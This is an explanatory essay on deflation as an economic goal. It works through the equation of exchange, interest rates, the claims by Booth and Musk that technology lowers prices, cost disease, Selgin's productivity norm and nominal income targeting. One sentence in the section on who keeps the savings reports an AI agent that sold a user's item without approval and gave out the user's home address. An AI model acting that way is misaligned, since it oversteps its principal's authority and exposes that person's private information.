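# Deflation as an economic goal: falling prices, the incentive to hoard, and automation

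## What deflation is and what it means to make it a goal

Deflation is a sustained fall in the price level, the average price of all goods and services. Central banks try to prevent it. A minority of economists and technology writers think this is a mistake. They argue that producers keep finding cheaper ways to make things, competition forces sellers to pass the savings on, and falling prices spread the gains to anyone who earns a wage or holds cash. In *Less Than Zero*, the economist George Selgin (1997) argued that the price level should follow the cost of producing goods, which falls in most years in a growing economy.

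The best-known objection is that deflation encourages hoarding, which means holding money idle instead of spending it, lending it or buying productive assets. If prices fall 3% a year, a banknote in a drawer gains about 3% a year in purchasing power at no risk, so its owner has less reason to lend it to a business or buy a machine with it. In a 2010 post quoted in Pragmatic Capitalism's *why is deflation bad*, the economist Paul Krugman wrote that "just sitting on cash becomes an investment with a positive real yield". If enough people hoard cash, spending falls and the economy slumps.

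### What counts as deflation

Part of the disagreement over deflation is about what the word means. In *Deflation* (2003), Willem Buiter, then chief economist of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, defined it as "a sustained decline in the general price level of current goods and services". Almost every word of this definition excludes something that people loosely call deflation.

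The word "decline" rules out disinflation, in which prices still rise but more slowly. *What is Disinflation?* (2024), from the Cleveland Fed, a regional bank of the US Federal Reserve (the central bank), gives the example of inflation dropping from 4% to 2%. The St. Louis Fed's *Inflation, Disinflation and Deflation* (2023) uses a basket of goods that costs $10 after a year of 4% inflation. If inflation then slows to 3%, the basket costs $10.30 a year later. Under 1% deflation, it costs $9.90. In the severe US disinflation of the early 1980s, yearly inflation fell from 14.6% to 2.4% in a little over three years, and prices were still rising at the end.

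"General" rules out a fall in a relative price, the price of one good compared with others. In *Deflation*, a 2002 speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, Ben Bernanke said that some prices are always falling, because productivity in one industry is growing faster than in others or because demand for its product is weak. He counted it as deflation only when broad price indexes keep declining. Televisions are often cited as an example of technology pushing prices down, and Luckbox's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Deflation* puts their fall since 1977 at 98.7% after adjustment for inflation. Because of that adjustment, the figure measures the price of televisions relative to other goods, and the overall price level rose a great deal over the same decades.

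"Current goods and services" excludes shares, houses and other assets, so a crash in asset prices is not itself deflation, though Buiter allows that it may help to cause it. Japan's share and property bubbles burst after the late 1980s, but persistent deflation in consumer prices began only in the late 1990s.

"Sustained" is the vaguest word in the definition. The San Francisco Fed's *What is deflation and how is it different from disinflation?* (1999) counts two American episodes of about a year each, in 1949–50 and 1954–55, as deflation, and the St. Louis Fed counts eight months of 2009. People who want deflation as a goal mean that prices should fall for decades.

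Statisticians track the price level with the consumer price index, which follows a basket of household purchases, or with the broader GDP deflator. These indexes tend to overstate inflation, partly because they are slow to account for new products and improvements in quality. In *Deflation in a historical perspective*, Michael Bordo and Andrew Filardo (2004) cite estimates that put the overstatement at 0.5 to 1 percentage point a year for the United States. A country with measured inflation of 0.5% may therefore already have a slowly falling price level.

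### The equation of exchange

To see what makes the price level fall, economists usually start from the equation of exchange:

M × V = P × Y

In the equation MV = PY, M is the quantity of money and V is velocity, the number of times a year that an average unit of money is spent on newly produced goods and services. P is the price level and Y is real output, the volume of goods and services. Both sides equal total spending in money, or nominal income. If people hold $200 and spend each dollar five times a year, they spend $1,000, and if that buys 1,000 baskets of goods, a basket costs $1. The equation holds by definition, since V is spending divided by money, so it can't establish causes on its own.

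For small changes, the same relation in growth rates is:

inflation ≈ money growth + velocity growth − output growth

If money grows 5%, velocity falls 1% and output grows 3%, prices rise about 1%. Prices fall whenever output grows faster than total spending. This can happen in two very different ways, and the table shows a pure case of each.

| | Starting year | More output, same spending | Less spending, same output |
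|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $1,000 | $1,000 | $970 |
| Baskets produced | 1,000 | 1,031 | 1,000 |
| Price of a basket | $1.00 | $0.97 | $0.97 |
| A $300 debt as a share of total income | 30% | 30% | 30.9% |

A price index would show the same 3% drop whether output grew or spending shrank. If output grows by about 3.1% and spending stays the same, the result is productivity-driven deflation, in which people earn as many dollars as before and each dollar buys more. If spending falls by 3% and output stays the same, the result is demand-driven deflation, in which people earn 3% fewer dollars and can buy no more than before. But output holds steady only if every wage, rent and price promptly drops by 3%. If some don't, firms sell less and lay people off, and output falls too.

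Real episodes of deflation mix weak monetary demand with growing supply. Buiter cites a study by Bordo and Angela Redish of the United States and Canada from 1870 to 1913, which found that deflations under the gold standard tended to have both causes.

Economists who accept the distinction still disagree about how often the benign kind occurs. Bernanke held that deflation is almost always a side effect of collapsing demand, and said he knew of no unambiguous case caused by supply, except possibly China around 2000. Selgin, in *When fear of falling prices becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy*, points to the years 1873 to 1896, when prices in most gold-standard countries fell about 2% a year while output grew 2 to 3%. By the growth equation, total spending was flat or growing by up to 1% a year, which does not look like a collapse. Yet Bernanke blamed the deflation of the late nineteenth century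 on a worldwide shortage of gold. In the equation, saying that output outran money is the same as saying that money fell short of output, so choosing between the two descriptions means deciding how fast spending ought to have grown.

Hoarding appears in the equation as a fall in V. Objectors argue that once people expect P to fall, V falls too, so a deflation that began with cheaper production turns into one with shrinking spending. A defender of falling prices has to show either that V won't fall or that somebody will add money if it does.

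### Interest rates, and whether anyone saw it coming

How attractive cash is depends on what else its owner could do with it, and the obvious alternative is to lend it. Lenders and borrowers agree on a nominal interest rate, the rate in money. What they care about is the real rate, which is the nominal rate minus expected inflation. Economists name the relation after Irving Fisher, the American economist who worked on it from the 1890s:

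nominal rate = real rate + expected inflation

Suppose a borrower and a lender agree on 4% interest when they expect stable prices. If they come to expect prices to fall 3% a year, the nominal rate drops to 1% in the standard example, which Paul Krugman and Robin Wells work through in their Macmillan textbook. The real rate is still 4%, because the borrower pays less interest in dollars but repays the loan in dollars that buy more, and the two effects cancel.

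If a lender and a borrower would agree on a real interest rate of 4% but expect prices to fall 5%, the nominal rate should be −1%. But nobody lends $100 to get back $99 when they could keep the $100 in cash, so the nominal rate stays near zero and the real rate is 5%. Bernanke's example was the United States in the early 1930s, when prices fell about 10% a year and a loan at zero interest had a real interest rate of 10%. Nominal rates can go slightly below zero. In June 2014, the European Central Bank began charging banks 0.1% on their deposits.

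The strength of the hoarding objection depends on how much more people earn by lending money than by holding cash, which is the nominal rate. With the same numbers, that rate is 4% when people expect stable prices, 1% when they expect prices to fall 3%, and zero when they expect a 5% fall. Moderate expected deflation reduces the reward for lending but doesn't eliminate it, at least as long as the real rate is comfortably positive.

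All of this assumes that people foresaw the fall in prices when they signed the contract. Suppose two people who both expect stable prices agree on a one-year loan of $1,000 at 4%, but prices fall 3%. The borrower repays $1,040, which now buys what $1,072 would have bought at the start. The real interest rate is a little over 7%, and the extra 3 points are a transfer from borrower to lender. If they had both expected the fall, they would have agreed on about 1%, and the borrower would have repaid $1,010, worth about $1,041 in the old prices.

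The harm in this example comes from the surprise and has little to do with inflation falling below zero. A borrower who expects 5% inflation and gets 2% loses the same 3 points, so Bordo and Filardo doubt that the transfer under deflation differs from that under a disinflation of equal size. Buiter sees one asymmetry. When wealth moves unexpectedly from debtors to creditors, more debtors default, and bankruptcies destroy real resources as well as redistributing wealth. People also can't count on forecasts to warn them. Bernanke cited a Federal Reserve study which concluded that hardly any observers, Japanese or foreign, had expected Japan's deflation.

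Deflation can be expected or unexpected, whatever its cause. A burst of invention can catch borrowers off guard just as a banking panic can. But when output has grown, the economy as a whole has more to pay its debts with, although a particular borrower may not (see the last row of the table).

### Forecasting, tolerating, following a rule, choosing a target

Some of the people who talk most about deflation don't advocate it. Elon Musk expects AI and robots to cause it because, as Fortune (2026) quotes him, "you simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as output. Tasneem Kanchwala's *'Money Won't Matter In 2036'* reports that he told *The Economist* in July 2026 that "deflation will be the issue, not inflation". He sees this as a problem to fight, and his remedy, described in the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy*, is for the Treasury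 to send people money.

In the same July interview, he also said that the government could "create money in the database", which is hard to reconcile with his other remarks. If it can, the money supply can keep pace with output and deflation is avoidable. Bernanke argued in 2002 that a determined government that issues paper money can always create enough of it to push prices up. Buiter concluded that sustained deflation is either a policy choice or a policy failure, however fast productivity grows.

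Anyone who wants falling prices has to say what the authorities should do about money. The least specific answer is to tolerate deflation. In *The Price of Tomorrow* (2020), the technology entrepreneur Jeff Booth asks what would happen if governments stopped resisting, so that "deflation happens at the rate it should". But no such rate exists independently of monetary policy. If output grows 3%, prices fall by roughly 3% when total spending is constant and rise by about 1% when spending grows 4%. A central bank that stopped resisting deflation would still have to set an interest rate or a quantity of money.

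Under a rule, the central bank commits to something other than a rate of price change, and falling prices are a by-product. Under Selgin's productivity norm, for example, prices fall as productivity rises, but they can rise in a year of war or failed harvests.

A deflation target is a rate of deflation that the central bank chooses and aims for. Milton Friedman made the best-known case for one in 1969. He wanted prices to fall at a rate equal to the real interest rate, which brings the nominal rate to zero. With a real rate of 4% and output growth of 3%, prices fall 4% a year and total spending has to shrink by about 1% a year. Selgin does not endorse this proposal because it calls for deflation faster than productivity growth. Friedman's proposal would also make cash as good an investment as a safe bond, which he saw as the benefit but which is also the condition that makes people worry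 about hoarding.

In 2004, Bordo and Filardo knew of no central bank that targeted deflation. Most aim for inflation of about 2% a year, the figure that CEI's *Retro Review* (2022) gives for the Federal Reserve, and they keep the target above zero largely because of debts, wages and the lower limit on interest rates. Switching to steady deflation would be a bigger change than it sounds. If output grows 2% a year, 2% inflation requires total spending to grow about 4% a year, while 2% deflation requires it not to grow at all. Prices would double in 35 years with 2% inflation and halve in about 34 with 2% deflation. From the day of the switch, a mortgage or bond agreed in the expectation of 2% inflation would also cost the borrower about 4 percentage points a year more in real terms than either side had expected.

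## Whether competition and technology push the general price level down

Jeff Booth, the author of *The Price of Tomorrow*, thinks that prices fall by nature and rise only because somebody intervenes. "The natural state of a free market is deflation," he says in OPTO's *The Natural State is Deflation*, an interview for an investing podcast. Put together from the book and his interviews, his argument runs as follows:

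1. In a free market, competition pushes the price of each good down towards its marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit.
2. Technology keeps lowering marginal costs.
3. So the general price level falls unless something stops it.
4. Regulation that protects established firms stops it, and so do governments and central banks that create debt and money.
5. If they let prices fall, everyone would share in the gains, including people who lose their jobs to machines.

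Booth takes the first premise from Alfred Kahn, the economist who oversaw the deregulation of American airlines. To show how low costs can go, Booth asks what a line of code costs to produce when other code writes it. He estimates that prices would fall about 5% a year if nobody interfered, and he cites the growth of debt as evidence of interference. In a review of the book, the writer Calum Chace repeats Booth's figures that world debt rose from $62 trillion in 2000 to $247 trillion in early 2020, while yearly world output rose from $34 trillion to $80 trillion. Booth told YPO, a network of chief executives, that it took this $185 trillion of new debt and monetary easing "to stop deflation".

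Elon Musk's argument is shorter:

1. AI and robots will greatly increase the output of goods and services.
2. The money supply can't grow as fast.
3. So the price level will fall.

On a podcast in November 2025, Elon Musk guessed that output growth would overtake money growth within three years, and that deflation and zero interest rates might follow (Pringle, 2025, *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the 'insanely high'*). The logic is sound as long as people don't start spending each dollar faster. Milton Friedman reasoned the same way about inflation, which he blamed on "a more rapid increase in the quantity of money than in output", a line Douglas French quotes in a review of *The Price of Tomorrow*. Musk's conclusion therefore depends on whether the money supply really can't grow as fast as output.

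The weak point in Booth's argument is the step from premise 2 to premise 3, where he moves from falling costs to a falling price level. Costs are also measured in money, and wages are a large part of them. If a machine halves the labour needed to make a product while wages double, the product costs as many dollars to make as before.

### Markups, wages and productivity

A simple formula for the price of a product shows where competition and technology come in:

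P = markup × wage / productivity

The wage divided by productivity is the labour cost of one more unit, and the markup is the ratio of the price to that cost. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and makes 10 lamps an hour. Each lamp costs $3 in labour, and with a markup of 1.3 it sells for $3.90. (The formula leaves out materials, energy and rent, which matter a lot for some products.)

If new competitors force the markup down from 1.3 to 1.1, the price of a lamp falls 15%, to $3.30. This is a one-time reduction. A firm with a markup below 1 loses money on every extra lamp, so even perfect competition could take only 23% off the original price. If the markup took ten years to fall from 1.3 to 1.1, prices would fall about 1.7% a year over that decade and then stop falling.

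In software, competition may not push prices down to marginal cost. Another copy of a finished program costs almost nothing to make, so at that price the developer would never recover the cost of writing it. Firms that expect such a price don't enter the market, which leaves the remaining firms with high markups in the industry Booth uses as his example.

Defenders of falling prices have an answer to the point that competition lowers prices only once. A text read aloud in Bitcoin Audible's *Read_941* argues that firms under competition can protect their returns in the long run only by investing in new knowledge, which lets them make more with less. If so, competition also speeds up productivity growth, which can continue indefinitely. This seems right, but it makes productivity the source of any lasting fall in prices, and productivity growth can raise wages instead of lowering prices.

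In growth rates, the formula becomes:

price growth ≈ markup growth + wage growth − productivity growth

The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) puts the trend in US labour productivity growth at 2.5% a year, up from less than 2% between 2009 and 2019. At that rate, if markups are constant, prices fall about 2.4% a year when hourly wages don't grow, stay flat when wages grow 2.5%, and rise about 2% when wages grow 4.5%.

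These figures make Booth's natural rate look too high. For prices to fall 5% a year at the current productivity trend, wages would have to fall 2.6% a year. With flat wages, productivity would have to grow 5.3% a year, more than twice the trend. Official figures overstate inflation, so true productivity growth is higher than measured, but only by about 1 point a year at most, which is too little to close the 2.8-point gap.

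What competition and technology do settle is the wage relative to the price. Rearranging the formula gives:

wage / price = productivity / markup

An hour's wage buys 7.7 lamps when the markup is 1.3 and 9.1 lamps when it is 1.1. This equation does not determine the wage or the lamp price in dollars. The worker is equally well off if the price of a lamp falls to $3.30 or if it stays at $3.90 and the hourly wage rises to $35.45.

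Prices and wages in dollars depend on total spending, which monetary policy influences. In the original example, each hour of work produces lamps that sell for $39, of which the worker gets $30. Suppose productivity rises from 10 to 11 lamps an hour and the markup stays at 1.3. If customers still spend $39 per hour of work, a lamp sells for $3.55 and the wage remains $30. If spending grows 10% to $42.90, a lamp still sells for $3.90 and the wage rises to $33. An hour's wage buys about 8.5 lamps either way. Productivity is the same in both cases, so spending determines whether the price falls. The difference matters to people with debts or cash, and to employers who can't easily cut wages.

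The former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers made much the same point to Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had written that technological progress is often deflationary and so may not show up in output or productivity figures. In *Response to Marc Andreessen on Secular Stagnation* (Summers, 2015), he replied that statisticians adjust for price changes when they calculate real output and productivity, so falling prices don't keep progress out of the figures. He also couldn't see how to tell deflationary progress from any other kind, because "the price level reflects the value of goods in terms of money" and so depends on monetary conditions. Andreessen has a better case if he means that the adjustment is imperfect. Luckbox gives the example of mobile phones that once cost $2,000 and are now ten times as powerful for a quarter of the price. The price per unit of power has fallen 97.5%,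 but a statistician who looked only at the sticker price would record a fall of 75%. Summers agreed that official figures probably undercount such gains.

During the productivity boom of the 1990s, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan believed that information technology had expanded the economy's capacity, so output could grow faster and unemployment could fall without higher inflation. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026), his views helped persuade the Fed to hold interest rates steady in 1996 when others wanted to raise them. The Fed let spending grow, and consumer prices kept rising every year. Greenspan could instead have argued for holding spending back and letting prices fall. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, the bank's president reasons similarly that AI could,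 in theory, reduce inflation and so allow central banks to lower interest rates. Lower rates encourage spending, so they would offset some of the downward pressure on prices.

Booth is right that policy has prevented deflation. By his figures, world income in dollars grew about 4.4% a year from 2000 to 2020. If it had stayed flat while output rose, prices would have fallen, but holding it flat would also have been a policy. The $185 trillion of debt doesn't measure how much deflation the central banks prevented, because people borrow partly to buy existing houses and shares, and those loans add to debt without adding the same amount to spending on new goods.

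### Cheap televisions and expensive tuition

Technology doesn't raise productivity at the same speed everywhere. *Why is tech getting cheaper?* (Rosoff, 2015) found steep price falls in almost every technology category, especially computer hardware, in 18 years of official US data. The exception was cable, satellite television and radio service, where Rosoff thought weak competition might be a factor. Other goods and services take about as much labour as they did decades ago.

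Suppose an economy has two sectors and people spend half their money on each. Productivity grows 10% a year in the fast sector and doesn't grow in the slow one. Markups are constant, and both sectors pay the same wage, because otherwise workers would leave the one that paid less. The table shows how prices change in a year under three rates of wage growth.

| | Wages flat | Wages up 4.5% | Wages up 7% |
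|---|---|---|---|
| Price in the fast sector | −9.1% | −5.0% | −2.7% |
| Price in the slow sector | 0% | +4.5% | +7.0% |
| Price index | −4.5% | about 0% | +2.1% |
| Slow sector's price relative to the fast sector's | +10% | +10% | +10% |

With the same technology, the price index may fall, stay about flat or rise, depending on wages. A central bank can still achieve 2% inflation despite very fast progress in half the economy, but prices in the slow sector then have to rise almost 7% a year.

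The bottom row shows Baumol's cost disease, named after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s in work on the performing arts. A string quartet still needs four players and about as many minutes to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago. But musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or fewer people would become musicians. Concerts therefore get more expensive relative to lamps, even though nobody in the concert business has become greedier or less efficient.

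Cost disease is compatible with deflation, since a concert can become more expensive relative to other goods while its dollar price stays the same. But it counts against Booth's remark, which Chace quotes, that technology "should be driving everything cheaper", because prices in the sector with slow productivity growth don't fall even when wages are flat and spending doesn't grow.

Booth blames credit and debt for the rising cost of housing, food and fuel. Luckbox attributes the rise in American education, health care and housing costs largely to government-supported debt, and reports that from 1977 to 2021 the price of new houses rose 385%, medical costs 821% and college tuition 1,422%. The US consumer price index rose about 350% over the same years, so new houses rose only a little faster than prices in general, while medical care roughly doubled relative to them and tuition more than tripled.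 Teaching and nursing are labour-intensive, so cost disease should account for some of this. Subsidised student loans may also have contributed by raising demand, but the price figures alone can't separate the two effects.

The fast sector also has to be large to move the index much. If people spent 20% of their money on it instead of half, the index would fall by only 1.8% a year with flat wages. The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* finds that nearly all the recent growth in American manufacturing capacity has been in computers, communications equipment and semiconductors, which make up about 3% of manufacturing output. Meanwhile, the AI build-out raises some other prices.

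Evidence from individual industries supports Booth's claim that technology makes particular goods cheaper. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (September 2026), industries with unusually strong productivity growth have had declines in producer price inflation, the rate at which the prices producers receive rise, relative to other industries. Some of these productivity booms coincided with new technologies. But inflation can fall in one industry relative to others even while the general price level rises. In the table, inflation in the fast sector is 9 to 10 percentage points lower than in the slow sector in every column, including the one where the index rises. The finding therefore doesn't show whether productivity booms lower the general price level.

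A study of US tariffs suggests how much productivity growth can limit price rises. President Trump raised the average tariff from 2.5% to 10%, and researchers at the Boston Fed found that the industries whose costs rose as a result in 2025 also had faster productivity growth. Firms kept output steady with fewer hours of work, so they passed on less of the cost. Reuters' *Boston Fed paper says strong productivity blunted tariff inflation impact* (2026) reports that tariffs and productivity together added 0.5 percentage points to core consumer prices, which exclude food and energy. The researchers estimated that inflation should have been closer to 2%, and they suspected that other, perhaps more lasting, causes had kept it higher. Their result is contested, since other Fed research found that firms passed the tariffs on strongly.

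Over longer periods, inflation depends more on the central bank's response than on the original change in costs. In a Richmond Fed brief, *Relative Price Shocks and Inflation*, Wolman (2026) concludes that a shock to relative prices affects inflation only temporarily unless monetary policy makes the effect permanent. This should apply to falling software prices as well as rising import prices.

AI raises a further problem of measurement, because a model can become much cheaper without making much of the economy cheaper. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, proposed a measure that deals with this, which they called autoflation. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, such as product designs, architectural work and data analysis, at a median cost of $200. For each project they took the cheaper of the human's cost and the cost of an AI agent that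 did the job acceptably. If no agent managed it, they counted the human's cost:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest method for each project) / (total cost using only humans)

Suppose a bundle has ten projects that cost $200 each, and AI can do three of them for $20 each. The total drops from $2,000 to $1,460, so autoflation is 27%. If AI then becomes 100 times cheaper, autoflation rises only to 30%. If AI stays at $20 but learns to do three more projects, autoflation doubles to 54%. Once AI is much cheaper than people, autoflation depends mostly on how many more projects AI can do, and further price cuts add little. In October 2025, the best agent that Mazeika and colleagues tested did 2.5% of the projects acceptably, so AI could lower the cost of only a small part of the bundle. Agents have improved a great deal since then.

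Autoflation also assumes that customers pay what the AI costs to run. A firm that does a $200 job with an AI agent that costs $20 may keep charging $200.

### Who keeps the savings

Whether a company can keep its prices high depends on how easily its customers can leave. Jeremy Siegel, an emeritus professor of finance at the Wharton School, expects AI to make leaving much easier. He made this argument after Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that can make payments (Pringle, 2026, *AI may prove disinflationary because agents can negotiate contracts and deals*). Siegel calls banks, phone companies and insurers "inertial monopolies" because they have long profited from customers who stay with a bad deal when switching is too much trouble. An agent that compares offers, negotiates the phone bill and moves savings to a better account would take away that advantage.

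Siegel made a similar forecast about the internet more than 25 years ago. He now describes the results as mixed, because people could compare prices easily but still had to act on what they found. Agents could do that for them if people trust them to act alone, but they are not yet reliable enough. In September 2026, a Muse agent in Toronto sold an item on Facebook Marketplace without the seller's approval and gave out the seller's home address.

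If Siegel is right, agents will lower markups, and the price level will fall once for each market they open to competition. Suppose banking, phone and insurance bills make up 15% of household spending, and agents cut them by 10%. The price index would fall by 1.5%. Spread over five years, that would lower inflation by 0.3 percentage points a year, which is welcome when US inflation is 3.4% but far too little to produce permanent deflation.

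Many people expect AI to have the opposite effect on markups. Rick Rieder of the investment company BlackRock wrote in 2025 that AI may push unit costs down and bring "expanding margins". In the lamp example, suppose productivity rises from 10 to 11 lamps an hour, the wage stays at $30 and the firm keeps its price at $3.90. The markup rises from 1.3 to 1.43. The worker's wage buys no more lamps than before, and the labour share, the part of the firm's income that goes to workers, drops from 77% to 70%.

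Market power reduces how much customers gain from a fall in costs, but even a monopolist usually passes on some of the saving, because when each unit costs less to make, it can profit by cutting the price a little and selling more. In the standard textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist whose cost per unit drops by $10 lowers its price by $5.

Rising markups also can't hold prices up for long on their own. To offset productivity growth of 2.5% a year for 20 years with flat wages, the average markup would have to rise from 1.3 to 2.1, and the labour share would drop from 77% to 47%. Booth suspects that large technology companies call for AI safety rules to protect their monopolies. If he is right, the rules would make AI services more expensive than they need to be, but they couldn't explain why the general price level rises year after year. That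 requires spending and wages to keep growing faster than productivity.

### Whether money can keep up with output

Musk's second premise would be roughly true under a gold standard. The government promises to exchange its money for a fixed weight of gold, which ties the quantity of money to the quantity of gold. Suppose output grows 10% in a year while miners add 2% to the gold stock. If people spend each unit of money as often as before, prices fall about 7%. Falling prices make mining more profitable, because an ounce of gold then buys more labour and machinery, so miners eventually produce more. But finding deposits and opening mines takes years, and in the meantime productivity growth lowers prices.

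Bernanke pointed out that modern central banks have no such constraint. The blogger Lorenzo (2013), in *what is it about money*, concludes that extra productivity need not change money's value. If output grows 10%, total spending has to grow about 12% to keep inflation at 2%. If output doubled in a year, spending would have to grow 104%. That would be unprecedented in a modern rich country in peacetime, but it would not require any scarce material.

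Getting people to spend the new money is harder than creating it. Central banks normally work through interest rates and bond purchases, and when rates are near zero, much of the extra money may sit idle. The government can then send it straight to households, which is Musk's remedy. Colliander (2026) reports in *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare* that cryptocurrency supporters have begun to use his call for a "universal high income" as an argument. His premise would hold for a currency with a fixed supply, but not for the dollar.

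Recent figures are also far from what he forecast. According to Li (2026), in *SF FedViews*, US output grew 2.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while consumer prices in July were 3.7% higher than a year earlier. Total spending was therefore growing by nearly 6% a year. Unless spending slowed, output would have to grow almost three times as fast to stop prices from rising. The Fed wants spending to slow somewhat, and raised interest rates in September, but it aims for 2% inflation.

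If AI raised output much faster than the Fed expected, prices could fall for a year or two before policy caught up. That is more plausible than the lasting change Musk and other investors predict. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, reports that Musk said in July 2026 that AI and robots would make money irrelevant by 2036. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla agreed, provided "the politics permits this great abundance", and has separately predicted about five years of cost cutting followed by "a deflationary decade". For prices to fall for ten years, spending would have to lag behind output the whole time, even though central banks aim for inflation and can create as much money as they like. That could happen if central banks changed their aim, or if they and their governments failed to get the new money spent.

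## Three proposals for letting or making prices fall

The three best-known proposals for falling prices differ in how fast they would let total spending grow. George Selgin wants spending to grow only as fast as the labour and capital the economy uses. Milton Friedman's rule sets spending at whatever level makes prices fall at the real interest rate. Many economists of the Austrian school, and many supporters of Bitcoin, want to fix the quantity of money, so spending grows only if people spend money faster.

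The table compares the proposals with inflation targets of 2% and zero, using an example year in which working hours grow 1% and capital (machines and buildings) grows 4%. Labour earns two thirds of all income and capital one third, so the two inputs together grow 2%. Better methods add another 2% to output, so output grows 4%. The real interest rate is 3%.

| | Total spending | Prices | Hourly wage | Nominal interest rate |
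|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% inflation target | +6% | +2% | +5% | 5% |
| Zero inflation | +4% | 0% | +3% | 3% |
| Selgin's productivity norm | +2% | −2% | +1% | 1% |
| Friedman's rule | +1% | −3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed money, constant velocity | 0% | −4% | −1% | 0% (−1% without the lower bound) |

In every row, an hour's work buys about 3% more than it did the year before. The proposals differ in what happens to debts and cash, and in how many prices and wages have to change.

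### Selgin's productivity norm

Selgin's rule is a formula for total spending:

spending growth = labour's share × growth of labour + capital's share × growth of capital

In the example, spending rises from $1,000 to $1,020 while output rises from 1,000 baskets to 1,040, so the price of a basket falls from $1 to about 98 cents. If a bad harvest had held output growth to 1%, the same spending would have raised prices about 1%. The central bank doesn't need to forecast productivity, only the growth of labour and capital, which is much steadier. Selgin also considers a stricter version that counts labour alone. Spending would then grow 1%, prices would fall 3% and wages would stay flat. He leans towards the broader measure, partly because it departs less from zero inflation.

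On one widely used estimate, American output per unit of labour and capital grew 2% a year from 1948 to 1976. Selgin calculates that under his rule, US consumer prices in 1976 would have been roughly half as high as just after the Second World War. Actual prices nearly tripled. "Half" overstates the fall, since prices that drop 2% a year for 28 years end at 57% of their starting level. Other estimates he cites put productivity growth at 1.3% or 2.3% a year, which would give 69% or 52%. The calculation assumes that productivity would have grown just as fast under a different monetary policy.

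Part of Selgin's case rests on menu costs, the costs of changing a price, including the time managers spend deciding on it. He imagines an economy with 1,000 goods and three kinds of input. Producers of one good find a way to make twice as much. If total spending stays the same, the price of that good halves and nothing else has to change. To keep the price level stable instead, the central bank has to raise spending slightly, and then the other 999 prices and the pay of all three inputs have to rise a little. Including the change in the first good's price, that makes 1,003 changes instead of one. A stable price level would require fewer changes only if productivity rose by the same percentage everywhere, so that only the pay of the three inputs had to move, but productivity never advances that evenly.

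Selgin also thinks that firms resist these price cuts less than cuts forced on them by weak demand, because they looked for cheaper methods in order to undercut their rivals.

In a 1999 article for the Cato Institute, he considers how debtors and creditors fare when productivity unexpectedly rises 2% and prices fall 2%. A borrower who earns $50,000 and owes $5,000 that year still pays 10% of their income. The payment buys 2% more than expected, but so does the remaining $45,000. If the central bank had kept prices stable, the borrower would have earned $51,000 and still paid $5,000, so the lender would not have shared in the gain.

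The economist Kevin Dowd asked Selgin why lenders should get a share of the gains from faster growth. Selgin answers that borrowers and lenders would probably have agreed on a higher real interest rate if they had foreseen the growth. Falling prices give lenders roughly that rate even if nobody foresaw it. Selgin's case is stronger when productivity drops, as after a war or a failed harvest. A central bank can then keep prices stable only by reducing people's money incomes, while their debts stay the same.

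Selgin argues that booms can arise because wages adjust more slowly than the prices of goods. If productivity jumps and the central bank adds enough money to keep prices stable, firms' revenues rise before their wage bills do. Investors mistake the resulting rise in profits for a lasting gain and bid up shares, and the boom ends when wages catch up. He thinks this happened in the United States in the 1920s. Prices were about as high in 1929 as in 1921, although output per head had grown 35%. Profits at a sample of 99 industrial companies rose from $416 million in 1924 to $1,065 million in 1929, while total wages rose only about 6% between 1923 and 1929.

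One boom and 99 companies are weak evidence. Scott Sumner, an economist best known for arguing that central banks should target total spending, offers a rival explanation of the 1929 crash. In *Some thoughts on Selgin's productivity norm* (Sumner, 2009), he suggests that investors correctly saw the deflation of the 1930s coming. He thinks the policy of stable prices was unsustainable mainly because there wasn't enough gold to support it, and that with paper money it could have continued indefinitely.

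### Does it matter how fast spending grows?

Sumner agrees with much of Selgin's case, including that prices should rise when productivity drops and fall when it jumps. If a huge asteroid devastated the United States, he writes, a central bank that kept the price level stable would protect holders of government bonds from any loss while everyone else suffered. But he doubts that prices need to fall on average.

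These are separate questions, and most of Selgin's arguments bear on only one of them. Borrowers and lenders who expect productivity to grow 2% a year can allow for it when they set the interest rate, whether the central bank plans for falling prices or rising ones. Sumner points out that a central bank could, for example, let wages grow 2% a year. Inflation would then average about zero but still drop below zero whenever productivity grew unusually fast.

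Both men favour a form of nominal income targeting, in which the central bank aims for a steady path of total spending and lets output growth determine inflation. If the target is 4% growth in spending, prices rise about 3% in a year when output grows 1%, and fall about 1% when output grows 5%. Sumner wants the central bank to make up for its misses. If spending was meant to rise from $1,000 to $1,040 but reached only $1,010, the bank would aim for $1,082 the next year, which requires 7% growth. The promise to catch up gives people a reason to keep spending during a slump.

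Selgin's rule is nominal income targeting with a low target. Cato Unbound's *Yes, the Lags Are Long and Variable* (2009) gives his preferred growth rate as 2 or 3% a year, against Sumner's 5%. Sumner explains in The American Conservative's *Another Round With Scott Sumner* that he chose 5% because it was the American trend before 2008 and seemed high enough to avoid widespread wage cuts and zero interest rates. He holds that nominal income growth is what matters and that inflation figures mean little, since they depend on how statisticians estimate improvements in quality. He also told Selgin on Cato Unbound (2009) that he "could certainly live with" 2.5%, provided the central bank targeted forecasts of spending.

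To show that the rate does matter, Selgin asked Sumner in another Cato Unbound essay to start with 5% spending growth and keep doubling it, to 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, arguing that Sumner would surely object at some point. The faster spending grows, the more often prices and wages have to change, and the further many of them stray from where they should be. Selgin also argued that fast growth is harder to keep steady, but Sumner was not convinced. The doubling argument is a good reason to reject 80%, but it gives little reason to prefer 2% to 5%, where the extra price changes are modest and slow wage growth causes problems of its own.

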